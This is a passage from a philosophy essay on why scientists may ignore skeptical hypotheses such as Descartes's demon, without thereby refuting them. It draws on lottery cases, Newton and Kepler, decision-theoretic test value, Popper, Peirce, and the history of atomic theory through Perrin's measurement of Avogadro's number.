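Suppose one ticket in a lottery of a million will win. My ticket is almost certain to lose, but many people think I am not justified in believing that it will. Yet I seem justified in believing that my car is where I parked it an hour ago, although the chance that someone has stolen it may be well above one in a million. A skeptic can therefore agree that the demon is as improbable as my ticket winning and still deny that we are justified in believing there is no demon.

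As we saw, Huemer replies that lotteries are special because my grounds for expecting my ticket to lose apply equally to the winning ticket. But his own example of the parked car causes trouble for this reply. Thieves in a large city steal cars every day, so I know that some driver who clearly remembers parking an hour ago is now wrong about where the car is. That driver's grounds are very similar to my grounds for believing that my car is where I left it. Huemer could say that they are not similar enough, but he would then have to explain how similar they must be.

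Another explanation is that evidence about lotteries is merely statistical. Huemer doubts that anyone can distinguish statistical evidence from other kinds without also implying that many seemingly justified ordinary beliefs are unjustified.

Scientists don't have to settle this, because they can ignore a hypothesis without believing it is false. Similarly, I can decide not to buy a lottery ticket without believing it will lose. If a $2 ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, it is worth $1 on average, so it is a bad buy. If the prize were $5 million, the ticket would be worth $5 on average at the same odds. A low probability is therefore not always enough reason to ignore something. Astronomers track asteroids that will almost certainly miss the earth, because a collision could be catastrophic and telescopes are cheap by comparison.

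Researchers may ignore a hypothesis even if it is not improbable. The probability that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died is about one half, but no historian is working on the question.

### Whether a hypothesis is too flexible

Isaac Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687 (Huemer's paper gives the year as 1787). It explained three laws that Johannes Kepler had found in the motions of the planets. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Mars, for example, is 1.524 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes 1.88 years to complete an orbit.

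The law about times and distances is easy to derive if we treat the orbits as circles. A planet at distance r that takes time T to go around accelerates toward the sun at a rate of 4π²r / T². If gravity causes this acceleration and weakens with the square of the distance, then for some constant k:

4π²r / T² = k / r², so T² = (4π² / k) × r³

Huemer imagines a philosopher who hears about this and suggests that perhaps God moves the planets directly and chooses paths that satisfy Kepler's laws. No one at the time would have doubted that God could do this, but Huemer thinks people would still have laughed at the theory. It would have fitted any other motions just as well, including planets that followed Kepler's laws until New Year's Day and then moved differently.

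An invented calculation shows how much this weakens the theory. Suppose we measure each planet's orbital period in years and its distance from the sun in multiples of the earth's distance. By Kepler's law, the period equals the distance raised to the power 1.5. Now suppose God could have chosen any power from 0.1 to 3, in steps of 0.1, for each of the five other planets known in 1687. If all 30 powers were equally likely and the choices were independent, the probability that all five planets would get 1.5 is 1/30⁵, or about 1 in 24 million.

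In Newton's theory, the force could also have weakened with distance at some other rate, but the same force acts on every planet, so the rate has to be right only once. If we give it 30 equally likely values as well, the probability that it is right is 1 in 30. The rate that gives the right orbital times also gives ellipses with the sun at one focus, whereas God could have combined ellipses with any times.

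The philosopher can add that God wanted exactly Kepler's laws. This raises the hypothesis's likelihood but lowers its prior, just as narrowing the vat hypothesis did for the skeptic. Flexibility therefore counts against a hypothesis only by making it improbable. The hypothesis of a demon who has to give me exactly the experiences of a real life isn't flexible.

Huemer notes that theists can do better by saying what God would want. If a good God would create only a good world, the hypothesis no longer fits every possible observation, but the evil in the world then counts as evidence against it.

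### What an uninformative test is worth

Researchers also have a reason, unrelated to probability, to ignore some hypotheses. Susan, from the earlier example, has a one in a thousand chance of having tuberculosis. Suppose the side effects of treatment would be as bad for her as losing one healthy month, and treatment would give her 50 more healthy months if she has the disease. Without a test, she would gain 0.05 healthy months on average from treatment and lose the equivalent of one, so she should refuse it.

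If 100,000 people like Susan take the working test, 2,094 test positive, and 96 of those have the disease. Treating everyone who tests positive loses 2,094 months and gains 4,800, for a net gain of 2,706 months. That is about 20 hours for each person tested, so the test is worth taking if Susan loses less than that by taking it.

The faulty test comes out positive equally often for the sick and the well, so Susan's chance of having the disease stays at one in a thousand whatever the result. Treatment is not worthwhile at those odds, so she does what she would have done without the test. The test is therefore worth nothing to her, and she loses money if she has to pay for it.

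The same is true of any test for which each result is equally likely under every hypothesis we are considering. No result changes the probabilities of the hypotheses, so the best choice before the test is still the best choice afterward. The expected value of a test is the average value of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the value of the best choice without it, so here it is zero.

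No experiment can distinguish the real world from a demon who imitates it exactly. A larger telescope would show the same stars either way. Searching for the demon is therefore pointless, whatever his prior probability and however much depends on whether he exists. Even if that probability were one half, it would make no sense to fund the search. Two scientists who disagree completely about the prior can still agree not to run the experiment.

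But the argument covers only observation. Thinking about a hypothesis might still be useful, because good reasoning could lead someone to see that their prior was unreasonable. The argument also doesn't apply to hypotheses that could produce observable evidence. Some simulations would have a grid in space, so looking for one has some value, and physicists can weigh that value against the resources the search would take.

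### Whether the answer would change what anyone does

If a demon imitates a real world exactly, food will still relieve my hunger and fire will still burn me. To predict what he will show me next, I have to work out what a real world would do, so believing in the demon adds a step to every prediction without changing the result.

However, two hypotheses can make the same predictions but give me different reasons for acting. Suppose a man is in prison for a robbery he committed last year. If the world began five minutes ago, there was no robbery, and it seems unjust to keep him there. If I am in a vat and the people I meet have no minds, my gift to a hospital relieves nobody's pain, although I will see the same grateful faces. Someone who cared only about their own future experiences could ignore these scenarios, but most of us care about other things too.

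Some scenarios would also change what we should expect or do. If the world will turn into plum jam tomorrow, I have no reason to save money. If I am dreaming, I don't have to run from the tiger I see. A Boltzmann brain should expect to fall apart almost at once, though it could do nothing to prevent it.

When a scenario would change what I should do, its probability matters again. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that hospital patients have no minds, my gift to a hospital does one billionth less good on average, and I should still make it. But a skeptic can describe a scenario with higher stakes, such as a demon who will torture me for a billion billion years unless I burn my books. Even a tiny probability of that may be too large to ignore.

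One answer is that another demon might torture me for the same length of time if I do burn them. If I have no reason to think either demon more probable, the two threats cancel out. This answer is incomplete because it depends on the principle of indifference, which has the problems we have already seen. It would also fail if I had evidence for one demon but not the other.

### Ignoring a hypothesis is not refuting it

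We have good reason to ignore a hypothesis if no test of it could be worth doing, or if it makes no difference to what we do, but neither is a reason to think it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from Newton's physics. His laws make the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction. Newton believed it was at rest. Nobody could have checked, and nothing anyone did depended on the answer, but this didn't make his belief any more likely to be true. The entry suggests leaving the universe's speed out of the theory and taking no position on it.

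We could try taking no position on the demon either, but that is what skeptics recommend. More is also at stake, because a demon's victim is wrong about nearly everything outside the mind, while a physicist who is wrong about the speed of the universe is still right about most other things.

Scientists can't reject the demon hypothesis in favor of the real world just because the demon is untestable. If no data can change the odds between the two, then no data can support the real world over the demon. Rovelli and Wolpert accept that, without further assumptions, no data could confirm or refute any law of physics, and that all of science ultimately relies on priors. Scientists can justify using real-world reasoning because it produces all their predictions. To say that the real world probably exists, they also need a prior that favors it.

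### Newton, Peirce, Popper and Stanford

Newton stated something close to this practice in his fourth rule of reasoning, which he added to the *Principia* in 1726. Under the rule, scientists should treat conclusions drawn from phenomena by induction as true, or very nearly true, whatever contrary hypotheses anyone can imagine, until new phenomena make the conclusions more exact or reveal exceptions. Without this rule, Newton thought, people could use hypotheses to evade any argument from experience. The rule doesn't imply that the imagined hypotheses are false.

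In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce objected to Descartes's plan to begin with universal doubt. Peirce thought that nobody can doubt everything by deciding to, and that philosophers should not pretend to doubt what they really believe. People come to doubt their beliefs for particular reasons. A skeptic can reply that this is only psychology, since a belief nobody can doubt may still lack justification.

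Peirce's later account of how hypotheses arise, which Norton discusses in *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives a better answer. In a 1903 lecture, Peirce said that when a hypothesis would make a surprising fact a matter of course, we have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. A demon would make my experience a matter of course, but so would a real world, and my table does nothing surprising that I would have to explain, such as vanishing every midnight and coming back at dawn.

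In a 1934 book, Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, a property he called falsifiability. A claim can be unfalsifiable without being data-independent. For example, no finite search could refute the claim that there are red dragons somewhere in the universe, so Popper would not have counted it as falsifiable. But one good photograph could confirm it, and each planet found to have no dragons would make it slightly less probable.

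Rovelli and Wolpert's dragons live on the dark side of the moon. If "the dark side" means the far side, the claim became testable in 1959, when a Soviet spacecraft photographed most of it. But the photographs can't rule out dragons that "hide very well."

Popper thought that unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and even true. He later wrote that nobody can prove or refute the existence of an external world, but he accepted that it exists because he thought the arguments for it were much stronger than those against it. He also thought that speculation about atoms had helped science long before anyone could test it.

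Some philosophers have argued that every scientific theory has rivals that fit all possible evidence equally well. André Kukla gave recipes for constructing them. Given any theory, we can suppose that it is false but everything it implies about observations is true, that the world obeys it only when someone is looking, or that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make it appear true. Kyle Stanford (2001) calls such rivals "familiar philosophical chestnuts" in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, and compares them to Descartes's demon in his encyclopedia entry. These rivals cast doubt on all beliefs alike, so they give no special reason to doubt a theory about electrons.

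Many philosophers of science therefore wait for someone to produce a serious rival. Stanford quotes Philip Kitcher, who asks doubters to "give us a rival explanation" and says he would then consider whether it was serious enough to worry about.

Stanford thinks this is too comfortable. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence already supported quite well. For example, the evidence available when people accepted Aristotle's mechanics also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived, including Newton's. Stanford expects that our own best theories have similar alternatives. Critics have questioned how much this history shows about present theories, but nobody has even this kind of evidence for the demon. A physicist in 1750 could reasonably have ignored the demon and still been wrong about gravity, because nobody had thought of Einstein's theory.

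### Atoms before anyone could detect them

Scientists work with some claims they can't yet test. For example, they argued about atoms for most of the nineteenth century before the evidence convinced nearly all scientists. A rule of ignoring whatever makes no difference to observation might have led them to ignore atoms.

For a long time, chemists more or less set atoms aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, many eighteenth-century chemists said they believed in atoms, but their laboratory work did not depend on that belief. They made tables showing how readily substances combine. Adding that the atoms of those substances attract one another made no difference to what anyone could test. Chemists were reasonable to leave atoms out of their laboratory work, even though atoms existed.

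John Dalton's theory of 1808 connected atoms to measurements. If atoms combine in small whole numbers, elements should combine in simple proportions by weight. For example, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make carbon monoxide and with 32 grams to make carbon dioxide. Experiments soon confirmed that many compounds follow this pattern. But in 1815 Jöns Jakob Berzelius pointed out that chemists could accept the laws of proportion without accepting atoms. Nothing else they could test at the time followed from Dalton's theory.

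The atomic hypothesis began to lead to new predictions with the kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell developed from 1859. In this theory, a gas consists of molecules that fly about and collide. The theory implied, surprisingly, that a gas's resistance to flow does not depend on its density. A thinner gas has fewer molecules to carry momentum, but each one travels farther between collisions, and the two effects cancel. Experiments confirmed the prediction.

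The theory also predicted the wrong values for how much heat some gases absorb, and Maxwell took this very seriously. A hypothesis that no experiment could refute would never have conflicted with measurements in this way.

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Pierre Duhem still did not accept atoms. Thermodynamics was a reasonable alternative. It required no assumptions about atoms, and it could predict the direction of chemical reactions, which atomic theories could not.

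In 1908 Jean Perrin began experiments on microscopic grains in a liquid, which jiggle constantly. If molecules cause this motion, the grains should become sparser with height, much as air does. The rate depends on Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. Let w be the weight of a grain after we subtract the upward push of the liquid, and let h be the height over which the number of grains falls by half. Then:

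N = (R × T × ln 2) / (w × h)

Here R is a constant already known from experiments on gases, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Suppose w is 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, h is 31 millionths of a meter, and the liquid is at 20 degrees Celsius. The formula then gives about 6.8 × 10²³.

Perrin's measurements gave N as 6.82 × 10²³, which agreed well with earlier, less direct estimates. The result could easily have been very different. If all the grains had sunk to the bottom, h would have been zero and N infinite, and if they had spread out evenly, h would have been infinite and N zero. Ostwald admitted that the experiments settled whether atoms exist, though Duhem never accepted atoms.

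Even in 1815, atoms differed from the demon because nobody had defined them so that no experiment could ever detect them. Scientists kept giving atoms more properties, such as weight, speed and electric charge, and each one added a way to test the theory and find it wrong. A skeptic who wants to protect the demon has to remove any property that an experiment might detect.

Scientists can also test a broad principle that makes no predictions of its own. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025), in *The life cycle of scientific principles*, argue that evidence can bear on a principle through the theories that satisfy it. A principle satisfied by only one theory succeeds or fails with that theory, but if a great many theories satisfy it, refuting one makes little difference.

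One of their examples is the perfect cosmological principle, the idea that on a large scale the universe is much the same everywhere and at all times. Its supporters had little evidence for it in 1948, but they used it to develop a testable theory, steady-state cosmology. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected radiation that fills the universe. Norton explains that the Big Bang theory accounted for this radiation, while steady-state cosmology had no comparably good explanation. Cosmologists gave up the principle, but it had been reasonable to take it seriously because its supporters had developed it into a theory that observations could count against.

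### What would bring an ignored hypothesis back

Norton says that a hypothesis incurs an "evidential debt" when it needs assumptions for which we have no evidence. If someone finds the evidence, the debt is gone and the hypothesis is admissible.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice explained a planet's motion by assuming the existence of another planet that astronomers then had to find. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving quite as Newton's theory predicted, so Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and he proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. They searched for it for decades without success. In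 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained Mercury's motion without Vulcan.

Changing a single number can turn a hypothesis that science sets aside into one it accepts. Rovelli and Wolpert set aside the hypothesis that entropy was at its lowest 500 years ago, a close relative of the "1000 CE" hypothesis. Changing 500 years to about 13 billion gives the past hypothesis, which physicists widely accept because a great deal of cosmological data fits it, at least if we trust the records.

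Evidence could also make some versions of the demon hypothesis probable. Suppose the odds are one to a trillion that there is a demon who likes to announce himself, and that tonight everyone sees the stars move and spell out his name. If this is a quadrillion times as probable with such a demon as without one, the odds become 1,000 to 1 that he exists.

The same message would be evidence against a demon who imitates an ordinary world exactly, because such a demon would never have sent it. No observation can raise the odds of that demon relative to the real world, so only a reason to give him a higher prior probability could justify reconsidering him.
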